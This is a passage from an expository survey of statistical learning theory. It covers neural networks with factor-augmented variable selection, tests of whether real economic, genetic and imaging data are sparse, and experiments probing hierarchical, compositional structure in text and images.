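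The network receives these averages and some weighted sums of the original variables. The weights in the sums form a matrix Θ, which training chooses together with the rest of the network by minimising the squared error plus

λ Σ min(|Θᵢⱼ|/τ, 1).

When τ is very small, this penalty nearly counts the nonzero entries of Θ. The network can recover the part specific to a variable by subtracting the factors' contribution from the original variable.

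Fan and Gu prove that, for bounded r and s, the prediction error is at most of order

φ + s log d/n + 1/d,

with log n/n in place of 1/n in φ, plus the amount by which training misses the minimum of the objective. The first two parts are the costs of learning the composition and finding the variables. The third comes from estimating the factors and vanishes if there are none. It shrinks as d grows, because averages over more variables are more accurate. Apart from logarithms of n, no method can improve on this order. However, the constant may depend heavily on s, and Fan and Gu leave open what happens when s grows.

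Like subset search in linear models, the method needs no restricted eigenvalue condition but is hard to compute. The theorem requires τ to be at most of order 1/(nd), or 10^(−6) when n and d are both 1,000. Every weight above τ has the same penalty, so the penalty's gradient is zero there and does not shrink the weight. Fan and Gu acknowledge that a small τ makes the optimisation hard. They set τ to 0.005 in simulations and 0.1 on real data.

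For additive functions, they also analyse a version with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which avoids this problem. The error term for finding the variables then rises to s²√(log d/n), which is 9.6 in the running example.

Letting training choose the averages as well can increase the error. Fan and Gu show this in a case where the model is linear and the output is pure noise with variance 1. Among the perfect fits, the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm has an error of at least order n/d, or 0.1 in the running example. With averages fixed in advance, the error is of order 1/n + 1/d, or 0.0011.

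### A test on economic data

Fan and Gu applied the method to FRED-MD, a collection of 134 monthly economic variables for the United States. They predicted three of the variables from the others in the same month, rather than forecasting future values. They used the data up to September 2009 for training and tuning, and the later data for testing. The table shows the share of the variance in the test data that each method explained, relative to predicting the training average.

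| Predicted variable | Fan and Gu's network | Linear model with factors and selected variables | Lasso | Factors only, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unemployed for 15–26 weeks | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.060 |
| 3-month Treasury rate minus federal funds rate | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| 6-month Treasury rate minus federal funds rate | 0.927 | 0.895 | 0.872 | 0.542 |

The network's squared error was 45%, 43% and 30% lower than that of the best linear method. (Fan and Gu give 55% for the first, which doesn't match their table.) The poor results for factors alone show that the specific parts matter a great deal here. The comparison includes no other nonlinear method, such as a random forest, so it is stronger evidence for nonlinearity than for this particular network. The inputs for each interest rate gap also included the other gap, which makes the task easier.

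### Fine-tuning with few observations

Fine-tuning adapts a model trained on plentiful source data to a related target problem with less data. In *SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso*, Chai, Fan and colleagues (2026) first train Fan and Gu's network on the source data and freeze it. They then train a second network on the target data, giving it the frozen network's prediction as an input along with the factors and any selected variables. The second network only has to learn how the target output depends on these inputs, which may be a much simpler function.

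With n₁ source observations and n₂ target observations, the error is at most of order

φ₁(n₁ + n₂) + φ₂(n₂) + log d/n₂ + 1/d,

up to logarithms and for a bounded number of relevant variables. Here φ₁ is the composition rate for the source function and φ₂ the rate for the simpler function that the second network learns. Suppose n₁ = 100,000, n₂ = 1,000 and d = 10,000. Let the source function have constituents with four inputs and smoothness 1, and let the second network's function have one-input constituents with smoothness 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms of the sample sizes, the bound is 0.035, compared with 0.113 from the target data alone. If the source data don't help, the rate is no worse than without them. Chai and colleagues prove a matching lower bound.

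The theorem requires the source data to cover every region where target inputs occur. It also assumes that both networks nearly minimise their objectives, which use the same kind of penalty as before.

Their test on real data was to predict rates of violent crime in 398 less densely populated US communities, with 1,595 denser ones as source data. The fine-tuned network had a root mean squared error of 0.133, compared with 0.139 for fine-tuning an ordinary network and 0.138 for using the source model unchanged. These differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.01. Fan and Gu's network, trained on the target data alone, had the largest error, 0.157. The data have only 100 variables, so this test doesn't cover the case d > n either.

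### Guarantees compared with the Lasso's

| Method | Prediction error | Right variables | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | s log d/n, under the restricted eigenvalue condition | Yes, under the irrepresentable condition and with large enough coefficients | Finds the minimum |
| Feng and Simon | s^(5/2) log d/n above the best network of fixed size | Weights of irrelevant variables shrink to zero | Reaches a point with no downhill direction, perhaps not the minimum |
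| LassoNet | No theorem | No theorem | Exact solution of one step, not of the whole problem |
| Fan and Gu | φ + s log d/n + 1/d, for bounded s | Simulations only | Theorem assumes a near-minimum |
| Chai and colleagues | The same kind of bound, with a gain from source data | No theorem | Theorem assumes a near-minimum |

A network with a good prediction bound can still select the wrong variables. In one of Feng and Simon's simulations, with 2,000 observations, the fitted network used 43 of the 50 variables although only six mattered. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, Fan and Gu's network missed two of the five relevant variables because their effects were weak.

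Part of the problem also occurs with the Lasso. In *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, Luo and Halabi (2023) argue that the group penalty shrinks the relevant weights too much, and that the network then includes irrelevant variables to compensate. They replace it with a concave penalty, similar to SCAD and MCP. Tuning also contributes, because cross-validation picks the penalty strength that gives the best predictions, which may not be the one that selects the right variables. *A phase transition for finding needles in nonlinear haystacks* instead uses ideas from hypothesis testing to target the relevant variables directly.

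A few theorems do cover selection. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) proves that a group version of the adaptive Lasso selects the right variables as n grows. The result requires very smooth activation functions such as tanh, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization* (Li, Wang and Ding, 2023) shows that if a two-layer ReLU network with few relevant inputs generates the outputs, an ℓ1 penalty identifies those inputs from a number of observations that grows only as log d. This matches the Lasso's dependence on d, but the result applies to the solution of the penalised problem, which gradient descent may not find.

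*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that an algorithm selects the correct input variables using the eigenvectors of a d × d matrix computed from the data. But the theorem requires on the order of d² observations, where d is the number of input variables, or 100 million observations for 10,000 variables.

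## 2013–2026: Tests of linear sparsity on real data

The guarantees for the Lasso, and for networks that select their inputs, assume that few variables matter. When d exceeds n, nobody can check this directly, because many sparse and dense coefficient vectors fit the data equally well. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence, and most of the economic datasets they examined don't look sparse. In human genetics, thousands of variables matter, though they are only a small share of the total. The assumption is safest in imaging, where engineers choose both the coordinates and the measurements.

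### The bet on sparsity

In their 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advised readers to "bet on sparsity". They argued for using methods that work well on sparse problems, because no method works well on dense ones. Tibshirani later restated the argument for ℓ1 penalties, writing that if the true model is dense, no method can "recover the underlying model without a large amount of data per parameter".

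The statistician Andrew Gelman replied on his blog in 2013 that in social science the truth is always dense. Older people know more older people, for example, and this tendency surely differs at least slightly between men and women. People also know more people who live near them, but the distance that matters differs between New York and Los Angeles. Such effects range from large to small, with no gap between the ones that matter and the rest. Since there is no distinct set of relevant variables to recover, Gelman sees no loss in failing to recover it. He still uses sparse models, because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable. In his discussion of the 2025 paper *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, he compared the bet on sparsity to Pascal's wager, and granted that chemistry and image reconstruction may be different.

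Tibshirani was writing about recovering the coefficients. For prediction, the bet's premise holds for some designs but not others. Suppose n = 1,000, d = 10,000, the noise variance is 1, and every coefficient is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/10,000. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, even the best method has an average error of about 0.95, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The data cover only 1,000 of the 10,000 directions in coefficient space, so no method can recover 90% of the signal, and noise obscures about half of the rest.

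Suppose instead that each variable is the sum of a common factor and an independent part, both with variance 1, and that the output is the factor plus noise. The best linear predictor is dense, with a coefficient of about 0.0001 on every variable. But the average of the 10,000 variables is almost exactly the factor, so only one coefficient has to be estimated, with an error of about 0.001. Factor models use this structure directly. Ridge regression also benefits from it, because it shrinks high-variance combinations of the inputs, such as this average, less than the others.

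Many economic variables plausibly share a few causes. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves that a linear model of such data has many small coefficients rather than a few large ones. The bet on sparsity therefore does not account for a common kind of dense problem on which some methods predict well.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

The Lasso can also predict well on this kind of dense problem. In the example with one factor, the 10,000 coefficients add up to only about 1, and the Lasso's slow rate depends on this sum, not on the number of nonzero coefficients. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) proves that the sum stays bounded as d grows in such factor models. It also derives a bound on the Lasso's error at the training inputs that improves as variables are added.

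One of their simulations has six observed variables in two groups of three. The variables in each group are near-copies of one hidden variable, apart from their signs. The best predictor spreads its weight evenly over each group, whereas the Lasso tends to select one copy and may select another in the next sample. This hardly affects prediction. Using one copy from the more important group instead of all three raises the squared error by about 0.04, compared with an output variance of about 35. Bratsberg and colleagues compared the Lasso with the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the ℓ1 penalty. The elastic net's coefficients were closer to the true ones, but the Lasso predicted better.

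Accurate predictions from a sparse model are not evidence that the true model is sparse. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a breast cancer dataset in which several sets of 70 genes predicted survival equally well. A researcher who found only one of these sets might have concluded that those 70 genes drive the disease.

### Six economic datasets

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a linear model that can be sparse or dense and estimated its degree of sparsity from the data. Each coefficient is nonzero with probability q, in which case it comes from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown variance. The model has uniform priors between 0 and 1 on q and on the share of the variance that the variables explain.

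The unknown variance is essential for a fair comparison. Suppose 100 uncorrelated variables together contribute as much variance as the noise. If only five matter, a typical coefficient is 0.45 times the noise's standard deviation, but if all 100 matter, it is 0.1 times. A model that couldn't shrink its coefficients this far would overfit with 100 variables, so it would favour a small q even if all 100 mattered.

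Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets with 200 observations and 100 variables, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. It came close to the true share when the variables explained 25% or 50% of the variance, but tended to find too few when they explained only 5%. The Lasso with a standard theoretical penalty selected far too few variables when all 100 mattered.

They then applied the method to six well-known datasets.

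| Predicted variable | n | Candidate variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 659 | 130 | Intermediate, with q around 0.23 |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 90 | 60 | Dense |
| US stock market returns above the Treasury bill rate | 68 | 16 | Little information, slightly favours dense |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 1.4 million | 144 | Intermediate |
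| Change in murder rates in US states | 576 | 284 | Sparse |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 312 | 138 | Dense |

Only the murder data clearly support a sparse model. The method included the square of income 65% of the time, one other variable about 10% of the time and the rest much less often. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 variables, but the data don't identify which 30. Many different selections fit about equally well, and no variable was consistently left out.

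Giannone and colleagues also fitted the models to part of each dataset and predicted the rest. Allowing at most five or ten variables generally made the predictions worse, except for murder rates. A single sparse model chosen by the Lasso or a similar method usually predicted worse than an average over many models.

If a few relevant variables are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones, the method can indicate a dense model when the true one is sparse. Conversely, the simulations with weak signals suggest that a sparse result may just mean there is little to predict.

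Later results are more mixed. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, found that whether sparse or dense models forecast the US economy better depends on the variable and the period. *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) allows both structures at once by testing whether a few individual variables matter in addition to common factors. It finds that they do in several economic datasets. Many small individual effects could also produce this result, although the test rarely detected them in simulations.

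### How coding creates and destroys sparsity

Giannone and colleagues point out that the same model can be sparse in one set of coordinates and dense in another. In the one-factor example, a single coefficient is enough if we replace the variables with their average and their differences from it. Even routine choices in preparing data can change whether a model is sparse.

A regression represents a categorical variable, such as a person's home state, by one indicator for each category except a baseline. The indicator is 1 for people in that category and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient is the difference from the baseline. Suppose 47 of 50 states have the same effect on the output and the other three have an effect that is higher by 1. If the baseline is one of the 47, three coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero. If it is one of the three, 47 coefficients equal −1 and the rest are zero.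 Both versions describe the same function, and least squares gives the same predictions with either. But the Lasso's penalty on the true coefficients is 3λ in the first case and 47λ in the second.

In this example, a baseline chosen at random gives a sparse model 94% of the time. Other patterns are not sparse under any baseline. Suppose a model has an indicator for each age from 20 to 69, and the output jumps by 1 at age 45. Then 25 coefficients are nonzero whichever age is the baseline. If the indicators instead mark people who are at least 21, at least 22 and so on, only the coefficient for "at least 45" is nonzero.

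In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) measured how much such choices matter in practice. They reanalysed three studies that estimate the effect of one variable and use a sparse method to select the controls. They changed the baseline categories, dropped different redundant controls, regrouped categories and shifted variables before taking powers. The first study, on abortion and crime, uses the same data as the murder example above. The other two are about Black workers in the American South after the Second World War, and about moral values and voting.

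| Estimated effect | n | Controls | Least squares | Sparse method, original coding | Sparse method, all codings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion rate on violent crime | 576 | 294 | 0.01 (0.76) | −0.16 (0.11) | −0.24 to 0.11 |
| White war casualties on Black workers' share of semi-skilled jobs | 4,903 | 2,252 | 0.12 (0.13) | 0.55 (0.17) | 0.24 to 0.69 |
| Moral values on voting for Trump, relative to earlier Republicans | 2,452 | 978 | −3.7 (1.4) | −1.9 (0.9) | −2.3 to −1.5 |

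The numbers in brackets are standard errors. In the first two studies, the estimates vary by roughly three standard errors, and the sign of the effect on violent crime depends on the coding. In the third, they vary by about one standard error. Changing only the baseline categories in that study moves the estimates less, by 0.3 to 0.6 standard errors across its three outcomes. None of these changes affects least squares.

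Researchers rarely report these choices. Kolesár and colleagues surveyed 50 highly cited empirical papers, 47 of which used sparse methods. They could determine how the controls were coded in only about a quarter of the 47. Some versions of the Lasso don't depend on the baseline, but they don't easily extend to interactions or other redundant controls. They also assume that some suitable coding is sparse, an assumption that researchers must justify from the subject matter.

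### Testing sparsity against least squares

When d is smaller than n, least squares works without assuming sparsity, so one can compare it with a sparse method. Kolesár and colleagues developed two tests based on this.

The first test compares how well least squares and the Lasso fit the data. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 500 controls, and the noise variance is 1. Least squares fits about half the noise, which leaves a sum of squared residuals of about 500. If a few controls capture nearly all of the signal, the Lasso's sum is about 1,000. A sum clearly larger than that means the Lasso has missed part of the signal. In this example, the test typically rejects sparsity once the missed part exceeds about 8% of the noise variance.

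The second test compares the effect estimated by a sparse method with the effect estimated by least squares. If sparsity holds, both methods estimate the same effect, so their estimates should differ only as much as the extra noise in least squares allows. Researchers often report a sparse estimate next to a least squares estimate to check the latter, but Kolesár and colleagues argue that a clear disagreement is evidence against sparsity.

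Across the three studies, at least one test rejected sparsity with the original coding for six of the seven outcomes. For five of those six, no other coding passed either. The six include at least two of the three crime outcomes, even though Giannone and colleagues found a sparse model for murder rates. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tests check the strict form of sparsity that confidence intervals require, with s log d much smaller than √n, and a model can violate it and still predict well.

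Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless the number of controls, d, is close to or above the number of observations, n. Under standard assumptions about the noise, a valid sparse method can at best reduce the standard error to about √(1 − d/n) times that of least squares. With 20% as many controls as observations, the reduction is at most about 11%. In their survey, 62% of specifications had fewer controls than that relative to observations, and only one paper had more controls than observations.

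The abortion study has about half as many controls as observations, so the factor allows a standard error about 30% smaller than that of least squares, but the reported standard error for violent crime is 85% smaller. One possible reason is that the sparse method leaves out controls that explain much of the variation in abortion rates, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

These tests require a comparison with least squares, which isn't available when d exceeds n. Statisticians developed much of the theory of the Lasso for that setting, where the argument for sparsity has to rest on other evidence.

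### Bias when the truth is sparse

Even if only a few controls matter, the Lasso can miss them when they vary little in the sample, as indicators for rare categories often do. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019) show in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods under limited variability* how these omissions distort the estimated effect of a treatment.

One simulation has 100 observations and 40 controls. Five of the controls affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 1, and also influence the treatment. The other controls and the treatment have no effect on the outcome. The double Lasso selects controls with one Lasso for the outcome and one for the treatment. When the controls have a standard deviation of 1, it usually finds all five relevant controls, and its estimates of the treatment effect are nearly unbiased. When the standard deviation is 0.4, the estimates are far too high.

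This happens because the Lasso penalizes the coefficients after rescaling each control to variance 1, which turns a coefficient of 1 into 0.4. The standard penalty removes coefficients below about 0.54. The Lasso for the treatment has the same problem, and if both Lassos miss all five controls, the estimated effect is about 1.1 instead of zero. Least squares with all 40 controls is unbiased and has a standard error of about 0.3. Its standard error is larger when the controls vary little, so the researcher can see the problem, whereas the double Lasso can report a precise but wrong estimate.

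Wüthrich and Zhu argue that changing the penalty can't solve this, because weak signals are hard for every method. They also tried cross-validation and another common way of choosing λ, and found no choice they could recommend in general.

### The genetics of human height

Geneticists can measure sparsity more directly because their samples are much larger. The choice of coding also matters less. A genetic variant is usually coded as the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2). Counting copies of the other version instead only flips the sign of the coefficient and changes the intercept, so the number of nonzero coefficients stays the same.

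In a 2022 study of 5.4 million people, Loïc Yengo and colleagues found 12,111 genetic variants independently associated with height, in segments that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these variants explained 40% of the variation in height, while a full standard set of more than one million variants explained 45%. About 1% of the variants therefore accounted for most of the variation that the full set could explain.

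The Lasso performs well on this problem when the sample is large enough. In 2018 Louis Lello and colleagues trained it on data from nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database. It selected about 20,000 variants, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.65 with actual heights, again explaining about 40% of the variation. The same approach explained about 20% of the variation in bone density and 9% in educational attainment.

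With s = 20,000 and d = 1 million, s log(d/s) is about 78,000. A sample of 10,000 people would therefore be far too small, even though 98% of the variants have coefficients of zero in this model. Height is sparse as a proportion of variants, but it has far more relevant variables than the ten in the earlier examples.

The selected variants aren't necessarily causal, since a variant can be selected because it is correlated with a causal neighbour. In people of other ancestries, where these correlations differ, Yengo's 12,111 variants explained only about 10–20% of the variation.

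Linear sparsity is less plausible for gene activity than for genetic variants. Bratsberg and colleagues argue that activity levels are noisy and share many biological pathways, so the best linear predictor is unlikely to be sparse. They cite a 2017 proposal by Evan Boyle and colleagues that most disease risk comes from genes with no direct connection to the disease, which act through networks on a smaller number of core genes. Even if the core genes are few, they may explain only a small part of the risk.

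### Where sparsity holds

The Lasso's theory also covers approximate sparsity, in which coefficients don't have to be exactly zero. Defenders of the Lasso often point this out, and it is a good answer to Gelman's remark that no effect is exactly zero. It doesn't justify assuming sparsity in the economic examples, because the tests by Kolesár and colleagues already allow for small nonzero coefficients. Gelman's stronger objection is that effects in social science have no gap between large and small. Approximate sparsity can hold without such a gap, because it requires only that the sorted effects decay fast enough.

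There is a better reason to expect such decay in imaging. In a row of 1,024 pixels that is dark on the left and bright on the right, most of the pixel values may be nonzero. But the simplest wavelets, which compare the averages of neighbouring blocks of pixels, describe the row with at most 11 nonzero coefficients. One is the overall average, and each of the ten block sizes contributes at most one more, because the edge falls inside only one block of each size. Real images also contain texture and noise, so their coefficients decay instead of vanishing.

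Engineers can check whether a complete image is approximately sparse in wavelets by deleting its small coefficients and looking at the result. Image compression has relied on this kind of sparsity for decades. In compressed sensing, engineers also choose what to measure, so they can use the random designs for which the recovery theorems hold. An economist who adds squares and interactions to a regression usually has no comparable reason to expect sparsity in those terms, and can't choose how the variables are correlated.

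Magnetic resonance imaging is the best-known application of compressed sensing. A scanner measures Fourier coefficients one after another, so taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. In 2007 Michael Lustig, David Donoho and John Pauly demonstrated faster scans using the sparsity of medical images. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first commercial products based on compressed sensing.

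## 2016–2026: Tests of compositional structure in real data

Compositional sparsity is harder to check than sparsity in wavelets, because nobody observes the constituent functions that turn an image into the label "dog". Researchers have built artificial data with a known compositional structure, worked out what traces that structure leaves, and looked for those traces in text and images. They have found several, but most also have other explanations, and none of the measurements gives a value for t.

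### What would count as evidence

Every efficiently computable function has a decomposition with small t, and so does every continuous function if the constituents may be rough, so the existence of one proves little. A useful test needs a more specific, falsifiable claim, for example that simple constituents form a tree with few levels. We can use such a claim to predict how many examples a network needs, how the correlation between two words falls with the distance between them, or which parts of an image change together, and then measure whether the prediction holds.

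Fast learning alone is weak evidence of compositional structure. A function of thousands of variables might also be easy to learn because few of them matter, because it is extremely smooth, or because the inputs fill only a small part of the space.

### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial classification task in which a grammar generates each input from its class label. The label expands into t high-level features, each of these expands into t lower-level features, and so on for L levels, which gives an input of d = t^L features. Each level has v possible features, and each feature can be represented by any of m synonyms, which are different groups of t lower-level features.

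The rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed. No group stands for two different features, so anyone who knows the rules can find a sequence's class by replacing each group with its feature, level by level. This procedure is a composition of functions with t inputs each. The functions aren't smooth, but each is a finite table with at most mv entries.

Here is a small instance with two classes, L = 2, t = 2, v = 3 and m = 3.

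| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AA, AB, BA |
| Class 2 | BC, CB, CC |
| A | xx, xy, zy |
| B | yx, yz, zz |
| C | xz, yy, zx |

Class 1 might expand into AB, and AB into xyzz. Each class has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strings, so the grammar produces 54 of the 81 possible four-letter strings.

A learner who doesn't know the rules can find the synonyms by counting. Strings that begin with xx, xy or zy always belong to class 1. Strings that begin with yx, yz or zz belong to class 1 half the time, and the rest never do. The nine pairs therefore fall into three groups, which are the synonyms of A, B and C. Replacing each pair with its group shortens the string from four letters to two and leaves only six strings to memorise.

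Counting works once the differences between groups stand out from chance. Consider one class and one position in the sequence. About m^L sequences of choices lead from the class down to that position, and they spread over mv possible groups, so each group gets about m^L/(mv) of them. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs from this by a relative amount of about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2). This difference is the signal. If there are c classes and n training examples, about n/(cmv) examples have a given class and a given group at that position, so the relative sampling noise is about (n/(cmv))^(−1/2). Signal and noise are equal at

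n = c·m^L.

In the small instance this is 18 examples, two for each opening pair. In general, m^L equals d^(log m/log t), a fixed power of d. With 128 inputs, t = 2, ten classes and m = 4, the formula gives about 160,000 examples, while the grammar can produce about 10^77 sequences. With m = 10 it gives 100 million, so a polynomial number of examples can still exceed the data available.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and measured how many examples the networks needed to cut the error to a tenth of the error from guessing. This number followed c·m^L closely as the parameters varied. Fully connected networks with more than L layers behaved similarly. At the same sample size, the inner layers stopped responding to swaps between synonyms, which suggests that the networks had found the groups of synonyms.

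Networks with a single hidden layer did much worse. In tests with L = 2, they needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible sequences, which grows exponentially with d. Deep networks whose features barely change during training also failed.

Depth doesn't help if the groups don't correlate with the class. When the rules make every group equally common in every class, the label is still a composition of small tables, but deep networks with the right architecture stayed close to chance accuracy, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible sequences. Parity is a special case of this task. As with staircase functions, gradient descent can learn the composition only if its intermediate features correlate with the output.

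Cagnetta and colleagues also compared the formula with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, the formula gives 1,250 to 34,000 examples, roughly what modern networks need. However, the agreement is weak evidence, because these values of L and m are plausible guesses, and L = 5 with m = 15 would give 7.6 million.

### Irrelevant positions

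In a photograph of a dog, the eyes can move by a few pixels without changing the label, and much of the image is background. Tomasini and Wyart (2024) add both properties to the model in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*. At every level, each informative feature is placed at random among b blank positions, and each blank expands into more blanks. With t = 2, L = 3 and b = 3, the input has 512 positions, of which eight are informative.

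This resembles sparsity in the inputs, but the informative positions differ between examples, so selecting a fixed set of variables would not help.

Blanks increase the number of examples needed by an amount that depends on the architecture. In a locally connected network, each unit takes input from only a small patch and has its own weights. A weight attached to one input position receives an informative feature in only one of (b + 1)^L examples, so the required sample grows by this factor, 64 in the example. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, and in the experiments its required sample grew by a factor of only (b + 1)², or 16. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for the exponent of 2.

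In their experiments, networks needed the same number of training examples to learn to ignore small shifts, to ignore synonym swaps, and to solve the task. Part of this pattern appears in real images. In 2021 Leonardo Petrini and colleagues found that, among common architectures trained on CIFAR-10, those less sensitive to small smooth deformations of an image have lower test errors. This sensitivity also falls as the training set grows.

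The other part is untested, because there is no established way to swap synonyms in a photograph. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with the model but is not specific evidence for it, because ignoring deformations would also help with images that have no hierarchy.

### Correlations across distance in text

In real text, the correlation between two words falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. If each word depended only on the few words before it, the correlation would fall faster, at an exponential rate. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark argued in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) that a hierarchical grammar would explain the slower decline.

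In the random hierarchy model, two tokens are related through their lowest common ancestor in the tree. Moving this ancestor up one level multiplies the distance between the tokens by t and divides their correlation by m. The correlation at distance r is therefore about r^(−β), with β = log m/log t.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, use this to predict how much context a language model can exploit. With n training examples, sampling noise hides correlations below about n^(−1/2), so the usable context grows as n^(1/(2β)). For the letters in Shakespeare's plays they measured β ≈ 1.4, so doubling the usable context takes about seven times the data. As predicted, transformers trained with shorter contexts stopped improving at smaller training set sizes, and rescaling the data by the predicted amount made the learning curves for different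 context lengths coincide. Wikipedia articles gave the same pattern.

These experiments support the link between correlations and usable context, but they don't show that the correlations come from a tree. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested the tree explanation directly on grammatical analyses of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The explanation requires the correlation to fall exponentially with distance along the tree, but it fell as a power law. It also requires the number of words between two points to grow exponentially with their distance in the tree, but the number grew as that distance to the power 0.72. The explanation further requires the expansions of two phrases to be independent once the types of the phrases are known, and they were not. Wikipedia and a collection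 of Japanese texts gave similar results.

The second failure arises because English sentences mostly branch to the right, so their trees look more like chains than balanced trees. A chain can still have t = 2, but errors can build up over many more levels than in a balanced tree. The power law in text might still come from a hierarchy of paragraphs and sections, but Nakaishi and colleagues note that the annotated collections are too small to test this.

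Power-law correlations could also come from critical phenomena like those in physics. In a standard model of a magnet, correlations follow a power law only at one critical temperature. By contrast, *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) finds that sequences from an artificial grammar keep their power law over a wide range of sampling temperatures, which control how strongly the generator favours likely symbols. So a hierarchy can produce a power law without a precisely tuned temperature, but the experiment used no natural text.

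### Predicting learning curves from text

The loss of a language model, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, n. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two properties of the text. The first, β, describes how fast the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them. The second, γ, describes how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the context gets longer. With a context of r tokens, the uncertainty exceeds that limit by about r^(−γ). The usable context grows as n^(1/(2β)), so the excess loss should fall as n^(−γ/(2β)).

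They measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Data for half the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 140 times |

The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch agreed with these exponents within the margin of error over most of the testable range. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, far below that of commercial models. γ is too hard to count directly, so it was estimated from the losses of trained models. The estimate is therefore not fully independent of the curves it helps to predict, although several quite different kinds of model gave consistent values.

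The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its usable context, so that the main benefit of more data is a longer context. Measurements for contexts of up to 12 tokens support this. Shallow networks and kernel methods should fail here, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. A hierarchy, which the formula doesn't assume, would explain why deep networks succeed, but the experiments don't rule out other reasons.

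A power-law learning curve is not by itself evidence of hierarchy. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks in a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links. Each step depends only on the current point, and correlations decay exponentially, yet the excess loss still fell as about n^(−0.75). They also replaced real text with text in which each token depends only on the one before it, and the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

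This is consistent with the formula, which applies only when a longer usable context is the main source of improvement. But the two sets of exponents aren't directly comparable, because Barkeshli and colleagues subtract an estimate of the lowest possible loss before fitting. They show that skipping this step can reduce an exponent by more than half.

### Changes that come in blocks

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Researchers can use them to look for hierarchy in data by adding some noise to a real image and letting the model remove it. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) did this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. With little noise, only details changed. When noise was added for about half of the full diffusion time, the class of the image changed abruptly. Beyond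 that point, details of the original could survive in a new object, and in one case a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

One test compared an image classifier's responses to 10,000 images with its responses to altered versions of them. As the alterations grew stronger, similarity declined gradually in the early layers, which detect simple features, but dropped sharply in the final class scores. Past this transition, the early layers were the most similar. In the random hierarchy model, too, the class becomes unrecoverable at a threshold, while the low-level features fade gradually.

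A sudden change of class can also happen without a hierarchy, for example if the images form separate clusters. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues therefore looked at which parts change together. In the hierarchical model, changing a feature high in the tree also changes everything below it, so changes come in blocks, which are largest at the threshold.

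In a test on text, a diffusion model filled in hidden tokens in 300 passages of 128 tokens each, 50 times for each passage and each share of tokens hidden. The resulting changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven to eight tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were hidden. In a test on 344 photographs, each divided into 49 patches, correlated changes peaked at 60–70% of the full diffusion time.

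The control was a set of random fields whose values are correlated over long distances but have no hierarchy. In these fields, the blocks kept growing until the noise was complete, with no peak at an intermediate noise level. The peak is therefore better evidence for hierarchy than a power law, which the control also has.

Still, one control can't exclude every alternative, and blocks of seven or eight tokens are too short to reveal much about the structure of a whole text. The measurements also rely on trained networks, which may introduce some of the hierarchy themselves. The shape of the hierarchy also depends on how we describe the data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that describing images by wavelets at several scales gives a hierarchy that is not a tree.

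### Local connections in image networks

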